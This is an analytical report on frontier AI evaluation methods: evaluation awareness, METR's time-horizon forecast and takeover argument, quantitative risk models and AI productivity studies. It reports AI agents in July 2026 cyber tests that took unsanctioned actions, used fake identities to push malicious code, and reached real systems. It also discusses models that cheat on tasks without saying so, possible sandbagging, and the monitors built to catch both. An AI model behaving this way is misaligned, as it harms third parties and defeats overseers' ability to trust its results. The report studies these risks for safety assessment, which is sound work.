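METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, doesn't by itself invalidate a capability score, because knowing about a test doesn't give the model abilities it lacks. It becomes a problem if the model responds by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) or by looking for the scoring program. It is more damaging to tests of propensity, which measure how a model tends to behave, because the model may behave better than usual.

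In an experiment published in April 2026, AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) on its research platform and took steps to hide where the agent was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. The experiment shows that clues remained for an agent to find, but it doesn't measure how often models notice such clues in an ordinary test or change their behaviour because of them.

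Evaluators can remove names, dates and other clues, as AISI tried to do, but AISI's experiment shows that it is easy to miss some. They can also read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol for METR's evaluation. But models often cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning, so a model might also recognise a test without writing that down.

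Evaluators can also build tests from records of real use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and counted the replies that broke its content rules. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2. Real conversations give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. The method suits common behaviour in chats, but it can't easily cover dangerous abilities, because ordinary users rarely ask a model to do things like attack a network over several days.

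### Tests that reached real systems

To find the limits of a model's ability, cyber evaluators often switch off its safeguards and give it a hard target. This caused harm outside the tests in July 2026, when Claude models reached the internet during security evaluations and hacked into other organisations' systems (Dey, *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, Reuters). Anthropic blamed errors in an outside company's test environment. OpenAI and Meta had similar incidents.

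AISI's own incident came later that month. Unlike in the earlier cases, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access (Liu and Gold, 2026, *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*). According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

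The incident also exposed faults in the measurement. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, although some agents broke them even with correct instructions. One agent left material online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

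AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most testing. The principle behind the changes, as AISI (2026) put it later that month, is that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

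Others have made similar changes. Anthropic now requires outside testers to isolate models with reduced cyber safeguards, keep them off the internet by default, check the system's security beforehand and watch the whole test. In October, US agencies issued voluntary guidance on securing test environments. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed on the subject. Its ten practices include limiting agents to approved network connections and testing the controls before relying on them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

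AISI and Anthropic still disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as better training and the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. If awareness is the cause, the improvement may not carry over outside the test.

Tighter containment may also make a test understate what a model could do for a real attacker. AISI had allowed internet access because an attacker would have it. For its cyber ranges, AISI is therefore building controls that limit what a model can reach online without cutting it off completely.

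## Arguing from a score to a judgement of risk

Once evaluators trust a score, they still have to decide what it implies about the risk of catastrophe. They often use an inability argument, reasoning that the harm requires an ability the model lacks, so the model is safe enough in that respect.

METR made such an argument about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. An AI system could automate research or escape control inside the company before its release, so METR had to consider the models OpenAI might build next as well as the one it had tested. The argument had four steps.

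1. Measure the model. Its 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval of 75 to 350 minutes.
2. Confirm that the model is on trend. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and the new figure fell between the predictions of a seven-month and a four-month doubling time.
3. Project a worst case six months ahead. This came to 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, with 20 hours as an outer bound.
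4. Compare the worst case with what the threat models need. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon was too short for a tenfold speed-up of AI research or for rogue replication.

METR concluded that the risk of AI takeover from OpenAI's agents over those six months was very low, provided that the trend held.

The second step justifies the third. If the model had been far above the trend, past growth would have been a poor guide to the next six months. For GPT-5, METR had avoided forecasting by limiting its conclusion to "incremental" development, which it defined as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR later acknowledged that this risked circularity, because evaluators who assume that ability will rise only a little will find that it stays low. A fixed six-month period avoids this problem but requires a forecast.

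### How METR projected the worst case

METR used the bootstrap, the resampling method it also uses for its error bars. Each resample of the data gives a slightly different horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a slightly different growth rate for OpenAI's models. METR projected each pair forward and, for every future date, took the 97.5th percentile, the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded.

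METR also started each projection 60 days before the model's release. Companies use models internally before releasing them, so OpenAI might have had an equally capable model two months earlier and might already have moved to a more capable one by the release date. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI had told it anything about this.

A rough calculation shows how cautious the result is. November to April is about five months, and the shift adds two. In seven months, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would grow to about 5.4 hours if it doubled every seven months and about 9 hours if it doubled every four. To reach 13 hours 25 minutes, it would have to double every three months, or the model's true horizon would have to start at the top of the interval, 5 hours 50 minutes, and double roughly every six months.

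METR believed that most other ways of extrapolating would put the upper bound below 20 hours. It became more confident in that limit after OpenAI shared confidential information, which readers can't check.

OpenAI's chance of exceeding the 97.5th-percentile projection could have been higher than 2.5%, because resampling captures only uncertainty about the choice of tasks and the past rate of growth. It doesn't account for a possible breakthrough in methods or an unusually large increase in computing power, and METR said it couldn't rule out either. METR had also been publishing forecasts of this kind for only about eight months.

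### Checks on the starting figure

If the first measurement was too low, the projection was too low as well, so METR looked for ways it might have underestimated the model.

| Change to the measurement | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 2 h 42 min |
| Leave out seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Count cheating as success | 3 h 50 min |
| Make both changes | 5 h 15 min |
| Use OpenAI's Codex scaffold | Under 1 hour |

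METR found the faulty tasks by reading failed attempts, so removing them was unlikely to lower the score. Removing them raised the horizons of GPT-5 and the other model by the same proportion, about 28%, which suggests that the faults did not hide a jump between the two. METR also used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of those.

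METR considered even the figure of 5 hours 15 minutes far from concerning. That is reasonable for the model itself, but the projection leaves less margin. If the worst case rose in proportion to the starting figure, leaving out the faulty tasks would raise it to about 17 hours. Counting cheating as success as well would raise it to about 26 hours, past the outer bound of 20. METR had good reasons not to count cheating that way, so 26 hours is a stress test and not a better estimate, but it shows that the outer bound was less generous than it looks.

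The suite also limited how long a horizon METR could measure. METR calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any model had achieved on each task. This horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR was therefore forecasting a level that it might barely have been able to measure with the suite.

Partly to compensate, it hand-graded the model's work on two software projects that it expected would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours: a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, and a text adventure game. Two versions of the model made a combined five attempts at each project. Every attempt failed, as GPT-5's had, although one attempt at the stargazing program got notably further than GPT-5 did.

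METR also had to consider sandbagging, because it expected the model to recognise METR's tasks fairly easily. Staff and an automated monitor reviewed 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning. The monitor raised seven alarms, all false. It had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging in an earlier test, so finding no real cases is some evidence that the model was not sandbagging. But METR called its evidence weak and said it was less confident than it would like.

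### What METR took on trust

Outsiders can't establish some of the facts the argument depends on. METR sent OpenAI a list of questions and published a summary of the answers. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and had shared any technique it knew of that would drastically improve performance. It said it knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results. It also said that the gains matched what it would expect from the increase in training compute, and that the model did not perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

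METR did not verify these statements and assumed for the assessment that they were true. It would have had little time to check, because the evaluation lasted two weeks and METR collected its main results again after OpenAI warned on 12 November that a bug might have affected the version under test. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days after that warning.

The assurances support different steps of the argument. A hidden technique that greatly improved the model's performance would make the first measurement too low, while plans for an unusually large training run would undermine the projection. Small doubts about each step add up. If each of the four steps had an independent 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all four were sound would be about 81%. If any step were faulty, METR would no longer have shown that the model was safe, though the model could still be safe.

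### Why 20 hours was supposed to be too short

The last step is the weakest, because no measurement connects a time horizon to a tenfold speed-up or to survival as a rogue system. METR did not say what time horizon either would require. It based its judgement on the agents' reliability and their record outside tests.

METR expected a model with a 50% time horizon of 20 hours to have an 80% horizon about a quarter as long, so it would fail more than one in five day-long tasks, such as building an expert player for a new board game. If the model's fitted curve had the slope that METR's figures imply for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its 95% horizon would be about 33 minutes. Estimates at that end of the curve are unreliable, but even if the true horizon were several times longer, the model would still be far from the nearly unsupervised engineering that METR thinks a tenfold speed-up requires.

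METR found that agents usually do worse in real settings than on benchmarks. Agents that could solve many hour-long coding problems made catastrophic mistakes when they had to stock a vending machine or organise a simple party. In METR's own trial, experienced developers gained little or nothing from early-2025 AI tools. METR therefore treated the projected horizon as an upper bound on what an agent could do at work.

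This reasoning is quite convincing for rogue replication, since evading police and fraud teams is extremely messy work. It is less convincing for research, because an AI company can remove some of the mess that holds its agents back by splitting projects into tidy pieces and writing programs to score them. METR's evidence from the developer trial also came from early 2025, while the forecast ran to the spring of 2026.

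The third step also depends on the fourth. If AI made researchers only twice as fast, rather than ten times, horizons might still start doubling sooner than past data suggest, and the worst-case forecast would be too low. METR's later estimate that AI had helped to roughly double Anthropic's pace in a year suggests that such a speedup is realistic. So a model can fall well short of METR's bar for dangerous research automation and still make METR's forecast unreliable.

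A sceptic could also complain that the threshold keeps moving. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was well past METR's one-hour threshold from 2024, yet METR now thought that 20 hours would still be low risk. The positions are compatible, because the earlier threshold was very conservative and crossing it only called for closer study. But METR did not name a new threshold, so nobody could tell beforehand which score would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

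### How the forecast turned out

In June 2026, two months after the date of the projection, METR's standard method gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours. That is below the worst case for April, and well below the roughly 19 hours the worst case would have reached by June if it had kept doubling every four months. On these figures, OpenAI stayed within the limit. But the horizon of its models grew faster than either trend METR had used for comparison, rising from 2 hours 42 minutes to 11.3 hours in seven months, which is a doubling about every three and a half months.

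The comparison is a weak test because the model's cheating left METR without a robust estimate. Discarding the cheating runs would have given an estimate of 71 hours. METR had also moved to a larger task suite in January 2026 and later corrected its curve fitting, so some of the apparent growth may come from the new tasks and methods.

Other developers' models came closer to the limit or passed it. METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. The second figure is higher than the worst case for April, but it does not refute the forecast, which covered only OpenAI. METR had calculated the growth rate from OpenAI's models and relied on OpenAI's assurances.

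For anyone worried about AI takeover, it hardly matters which company builds the dangerous system. METR's forecast could be right about OpenAI while another company's model exceeded it. A forecast for the whole field would have to start from the most capable model anywhere, and no single company could confirm what the others were training.

METR's broader conclusion still seems to hold. Its 2026 assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol and of agents inside four companies found neither fully automated AI research nor a rogue deployment that could survive a determined effort to shut it down. But these are also METR's judgements, so they are not an independent check on its reasoning.

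### From a benchmark score to expected harm

Some researchers would replace the verdict "very low" with a calculation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to do so. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in managing AI risks. They turn a threat model into a risk model, in which every step has a probability or a quantity attached. For the misuse of AI by criminals, the basic formula is:

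expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack has several steps and succeeds only if all of them work. To get its chance of success, multiply together the probability that each step works, given that the earlier ones have.

In one step, for example, criminals break into a company through a vulnerable website. The researchers first use past incidents to estimate how often this would work without AI, and have an expert review the estimate. Next, they choose a benchmark with relevant tasks, rank the tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each of these, they ask experts to imagine a model that solves it more than nine times in ten but mostly fails at anything harder, and to estimate how likely the criminals would be to get in if they had full use of that model. The answers give a rough curve from benchmark performance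 to the probability that the step succeeds.

The experts answer similar questions about the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage. For each estimate, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. They discuss their reasons and then estimate again. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws random values from one expert's ranges and multiplies them. Repeating this many times with different experts produces a range of possible harm instead of a single figure.

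Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad baseline numbers. They sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, having secretly falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging, but he was only one person, and he was checking figures from before AI, which are easier to estimate than what AI would change.

### Ransomware against small companies

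*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In the one it documents most fully, gangs of about ten people steal data from companies with 75 to 250 employees, encrypt the companies' files, and demand a ransom.

Two preparatory steps always succeed in the model. The most likely values for the other nine steps, without AI, multiply to 6.4%:

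0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

With ten gangs that each make 200 attempts a year, and damage of about $0.8 million per successful attack, the total is:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Most of the damage is the cost of recovery, at $650,000. The rest is ransom, which averages $165,000 per victim because about 30% of victims pay and the mean payment is around $550,000. As a check, Murray and colleagues calculated that each gang member would bring in about $210,000 a year before costs, which they found plausible compared with what they knew of real gangs.

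They then estimated the same quantities for criminals using the best AI of October 2025, and for criminals using a model that could solve every task in the two benchmarks they used, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The table gives the most likely value of several factors.

| Factor | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves both benchmarks |
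|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of breaking in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Chance of gaining more control of the system | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.65 million | $0.70 million | $0.76 million |
| Total damage per year | $102 million | $103 million | $196 million |
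| 5th to 95th percentile of the total | Not calculated for this figure | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The totals aren't comparable, although they suggest that the AI of 2025 made almost no difference. The baseline of $102 million comes from multiplying the most likely values, while the other two totals are the most likely values in a simulation. Multiplying the most likely values with AI in the same way gives roughly $260 million and $590 million. Murray and colleagues warn that combining most likely values like this is statistically unsound because the distributions are lopsided. Still, the same estimates give $103 million by simulation and $260 million by multiplication.

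The answer also depends heavily on whom the researchers ask. The AI columns in the table come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Murray and colleagues had also recruited nine human experts for this scenario, out of 43 they approached. The human experts and the model gave similar probabilities for the steps of an attack, but the model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

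For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had estimates only from the simulated experts. In two of these, ransomware attacks on large companies and state espionage, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. One reason was that the simulated experts' estimates took into account that AI tools might hinder attackers. The other was that their ranges were narrower than the baseline's, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. This second effect comes from the method and doesn't reflect a real drop in risk.

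### The objection that benchmarks do not map to harm

Both approaches start from a benchmark, and critics doubt that a benchmark score can be converted into an estimate of harm at all. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks that claim to measure the safety of AI systems. They found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of tests a model passes or fails. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Yu and colleagues object to treating pass or fail rates as probabilities of harm in the world. Halving a model's score for toxic language, for example, need not halve the damage its language does.

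Part of the problem is that a test's designers choose the proportion of each kind of dangerous request. In an example from Yu and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of requests about self-harm (97.8%) and hateful requests (95.1%), but people make hateful requests almost three times as often. After allowing for this, Yu and colleagues find that the model answers about six times as many hateful requests as requests about self-harm.

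Most of these benchmarks test how a model behaves, for example whether it refuses, so the percentages don't apply to capability evaluations. The underlying objection still applies, because a pass rate on hacking puzzles doesn't measure how many criminals will use the model, whom they will attack, or how good the victims' backups are.

METR can partly avoid the objection because it needs only an upper bound on real-world capability. If agents nearly always do better on tidy tasks than in real work, a low score is reassuring even though nobody knows exactly how the two are related. This argument weakens as scores rise, because a high upper bound rules out little.

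SaferAI's researchers agree that capability scores are a poor substitute for risk, and they built their models to supply the missing factors. But they concede that no objective data link a benchmark score to the quantities in their models, so they rely on experts' opinions for the link. Some of these links are strained. For instance, Murray and colleagues had no benchmark for negotiating a ransom, so they used Cybench for that step, reasoning that its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well criminals could encrypt a victim's files. The objection that scores are a poor substitute for risk still applies to their method, although readers can see which step it affects.

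### False precision or unstated judgement

Murray and colleagues argue that the main advantage of numbers is that they can turn out to be wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly damage doesn't change, its builders have to find out why. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is consistent with almost any result. Numbers also let experts see where they disagree. For example, two people who both call a risk low may find that one expects 12 gangs and the other 60.

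Murray and colleagues point to aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators can't set such a limit for AI while assessments describe risk in words rather than numbers.

AI lacks the records of failures that aviation has. With the AI of October 2025, the range for the ransomware scenario runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion, a factor of about 200, and it leaves out many of the ways the risk model itself could be wrong. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers get past any safeguards and that defenders don't adapt. They also leave out the likelihood that better odds of success would attract more criminals, beyond whatever the experts allowed for when they estimated each factor. A decision-maker who sees "$103 million" in a summary may never learn about the range or these assumptions.

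The researchers acknowledge the problem and advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They recommend using them for comparisons instead, such as which step of an attack AI helps most. This is sensible, but the comparisons have some of the same faults. When simulated experts' estimates suggest that AI helps ransomware attacks on small companies but hinders attacks on large ones, a security team can't easily tell how much of the difference is real.

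A supporter of METR's approach could add that expected annual damage is the wrong measure for catastrophes. The $102 million in the example is the total damage from about 128 successful attacks, each far below the California law's threshold of $1 billion from a single incident. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks in which rare, extreme events do most of the harm, and they want researchers to model these separately. Loss of control has no baseline, because the harm cannot happen without AI. The method therefore has the most data on frequent crimes and the least on the disasters that first led people to evaluate frontier models.

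None of this makes an unstated judgement more accurate. When METR decided that 20 hours was too short, it was also estimating how an ability translates into harm, and readers can't see how uncertain that estimate was. METR published its reasons in detail, and would probably answer that an honest qualitative judgement is better than a number nobody believes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why neither side can appeal to settled practice. It finds that researchers have made comparatively little use of established risk methods for frontier AI, and that the technology changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form.

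The two approaches could be combined to address the weakest point in METR's argument, the missing step from a model's time horizon to its effect on the speed of AI research. An evaluator could ask a group of AI researchers a question like SaferAI's: if the best available model had a 20-hour time horizon, how much faster would your laboratory work? Their answers would probably vary a great deal, but they would provide a range of estimates that others could dispute. The evaluator could also ask them to name, before the next model arrives, the time horizon at which they would expect a tenfold speed-up.

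## Checking test scores against real work

METR's argument lacked a step linking a model's test score to its effect on the speed of AI research. Nobody can safely watch a model replicate in the wild, but evaluators can partly observe its effect on research, because AI companies use their own models for research every day. If the models help, the effect should show up in how long tasks take, how much researchers produce and how fast the next models improve.

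A test leaves out much of what decides whether a model's help is worth having. Test tasks come with complete instructions, and software scores the result. At work, someone has to explain the job to the model, check and correct its output, and fit it into a larger project. People also choose which jobs to give the model, and may choose badly. METR therefore needed evidence from outside the test to judge how far AI companies are from the tenfold speed-up that it treats as a precursor to takeover.

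### The 2025 trial with experienced developers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers supplied 246 tasks from projects they already worked on, such as fixing bugs and adding features. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, so it could compare each developer's work with and without it. When AI was allowed, most chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

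Tasks in the trial took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster, according to IBM's Japanese article on the trial, *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか*. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told IBM that the study could not yet explain the gap.

The slowdown is now a historical result, measured in a few people who knew their projects very well and used tools that developers have since replaced. Familiarity had made METR's own maintainers much faster than skilled contractors, so an expert on a familiar project probably has less to gain from an assistant than a newcomer does. The participants' mistaken beliefs remain more useful as evidence than the slowdown itself. They misjudged even the direction of the effect just after doing the work, which is a reason to distrust any estimate of AI's benefits that relies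 on asking its users.

Test scores can mislead in a similar way. In August 2025 METR reported on an agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that attempted 18 tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but human reviewers judged none of that code ready to merge as it stood. Common faults included missing documentation and too few tests of the new code. Code that passes can still save a developer time, but someone has to finish it. The gap between test scores and usable code may be smaller inside an AI company, where researchers often write code for a single experiment and can tolerate some messiness in it.

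### Why METR changed the experiment

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR considered the data unreliable. Many more developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so their reports of how long each task took were of little use.

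The trial also had too few of the tasks that developers expected AI to help with most. Suppose AI halves the time on half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer keeps the tasks AI speeds up out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI, the researchers will measure no effect. METR (2026) thought this selection affected only a minority of people and tasks, but concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound on the benefit and that the bias would get worse as models improved.

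By November, METR had piloted a study design in which no participant has to work without AI. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone tried to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model. Researchers gave each participant eight hours of active working time and randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

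This design avoids most of the selection problem, because participants can't withhold a task and nobody has to work without AI. But it measures the gain from one model to another rather than the gain over no AI. It also reintroduces some of the artificiality that METR had tried to avoid, since the pilot used one well-defined problem with a numerical score. METR published the pilot as an unpolished research note, and the results show more about whether the method can work than about research in general.

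### What 349 technical workers reported

Surveys avoid these difficulties but rely on people's judgement. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 people who do technical work. They included 129 academics and PhD students, the largest group, as well as 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. METR asked respondents about their speed and, in three different ways, about the value of what they produced.

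AI can speed up a task by much more than it increases the value of the work. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten, and would never have built it without AI. The speedup is tenfold, but if the dashboard is worth no more to the project than an hour of ordinary work, the gain in value is zero.

The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median gains in value were 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. On one value question, respondents put their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times a year later. March 2025 falls within the period when METR's trial measured a slowdown. The two groups did different work, so the results don't strictly conflict, but the comparison gives little reason to think people remember the effect more accurately than they perceive it at the time.

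METR had its own reasons to doubt the size of the gains. Its staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other subgroup. METR leaned weakly towards thinking that they were better calibrated, rather than too influenced by their employer's findings. It also examined the seven respondents who had given at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

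The survey's sample was not representative either. METR found people largely through GitHub, university directories, social media and its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed replied. AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which is consistent with a large benefit. But employers receive most of the value of their employees' work, so METR considered this weak evidence too.

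### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Companies use such surveys in their safety arguments. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Much of the evidence was private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the model.

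In its original review, published in May, METR judged that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were badly framed. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also wrongly counted one missing answer as a "no".

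METR notes that Anthropic's published safety documents for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 relied on surveys of fewer than 20 people. One missing answer matters more in a survey that small than in a survey of thousands. Even a unanimous result from so few people can miss a sizeable minority. Suppose a company asks 15 randomly chosen employees whether a model can do some part of their job. If 18% of the whole staff would say yes, all 15 would still say no about 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05).

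METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning, which dealt mainly with full automation. AI could greatly accelerate research long before it replaced the researchers, and that acceleration could contribute to the same danger.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Since the model's release, METR's own evaluations had suggested that it could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

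A reviewer therefore has to judge the conclusion separately from the support for it. The reviewer can test the support by asking whether the evidence would have looked different if the risk were high. Suppose a small group of employees would report nothing worrying 95% of the time if the risk was low, and 80% of the time if it was high. Someone who started at even odds and then learned that the employees had reported nothing worrying should raise their probability of low risk only to about 54%.

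The evidence that persuaded METR arrived after Anthropic had released the model, too late to inform that decision. If the model had been dangerous, the same weak survey might have produced the same reassuring answer. METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answer options, and other measures that would give earlier warning.

### From faster coding to faster research

Anthropic has since published much larger figures. In the second quarter of 2026, its developers produced eight times as much code as before it introduced coding agents, though The Decoder quotes the company's warning that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March survey of 130 employees, the median respondent thought Mythos Preview multiplied their output by four, and Anthropic suspected the real figure was somewhat lower.

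Even a real eightfold gain in coding can produce a modest gain overall. Take a researcher who spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and 20 hours on everything else, such as choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the same week's work takes:

20/8 + 20 = 22.5 hours

If a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding and that coding becomes eight times as fast, the week's work takes 22.5 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even if the code appeared instantly, the other 20 hours would remain, so the speed-up could not exceed two times. For someone who codes for only eight hours a week, the same gain cuts 40 hours to 33, a speed-up of about 1.2 times.

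But researchers can change their mix of work. They can still spend 20 hours coding and produce far more code, some of which will be useful. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, accounts for this with a standard economic formula. If coding took a share *β* of researchers' time before AI, and they now produce *M* times as much code, their research output grows by a factor of *M*^*β*. For example, if coding took half their time and they now produce eight times as much code, their output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

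AI research also uses computing power for experiments, and a faster researcher doesn't automatically get more of it. Kwa uses a rough estimate from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of research grows with researchers' output to the power 0.55. If output rises 2.8 times, the pace rises about 1.8 times (2.8^0.55). By this estimate, too, a company producing eight times the code does research a little less than twice as fast.

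The code count is probably the weakest input. Developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote more lines when they could use AI, and Kwa tentatively puts the factor at 1.83. If the same applies at Anthropic, useful code increased about 4.4 times, which gives 2.1 for the researchers and 1.5 for the company. Some of the new code may also have little value. But Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code, which is surely too pessimistic. Some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

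The help is also uneven within technical work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. As agents take over more kinds of task, less slow work remains, and further gains on the fast tasks have more effect on overall speed.

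### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Estimates built up from hours and lines of code depend on many assumptions, so METR also measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

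The researchers interviewed about 15 employees. According to the extracts Mowshowitz reproduces, they also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, records of how much code people wrote, and internal surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

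The main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the company's score on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 in the safety document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

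Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes this judgement to most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

The estimate varies with the method. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

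METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but that other causes played a large part in late 2025. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, it alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times. Kwa's formula gives a similar figure for eight times the code, which is mildly encouraging for both methods, though both are uncertain enough that the agreement is partly luck.

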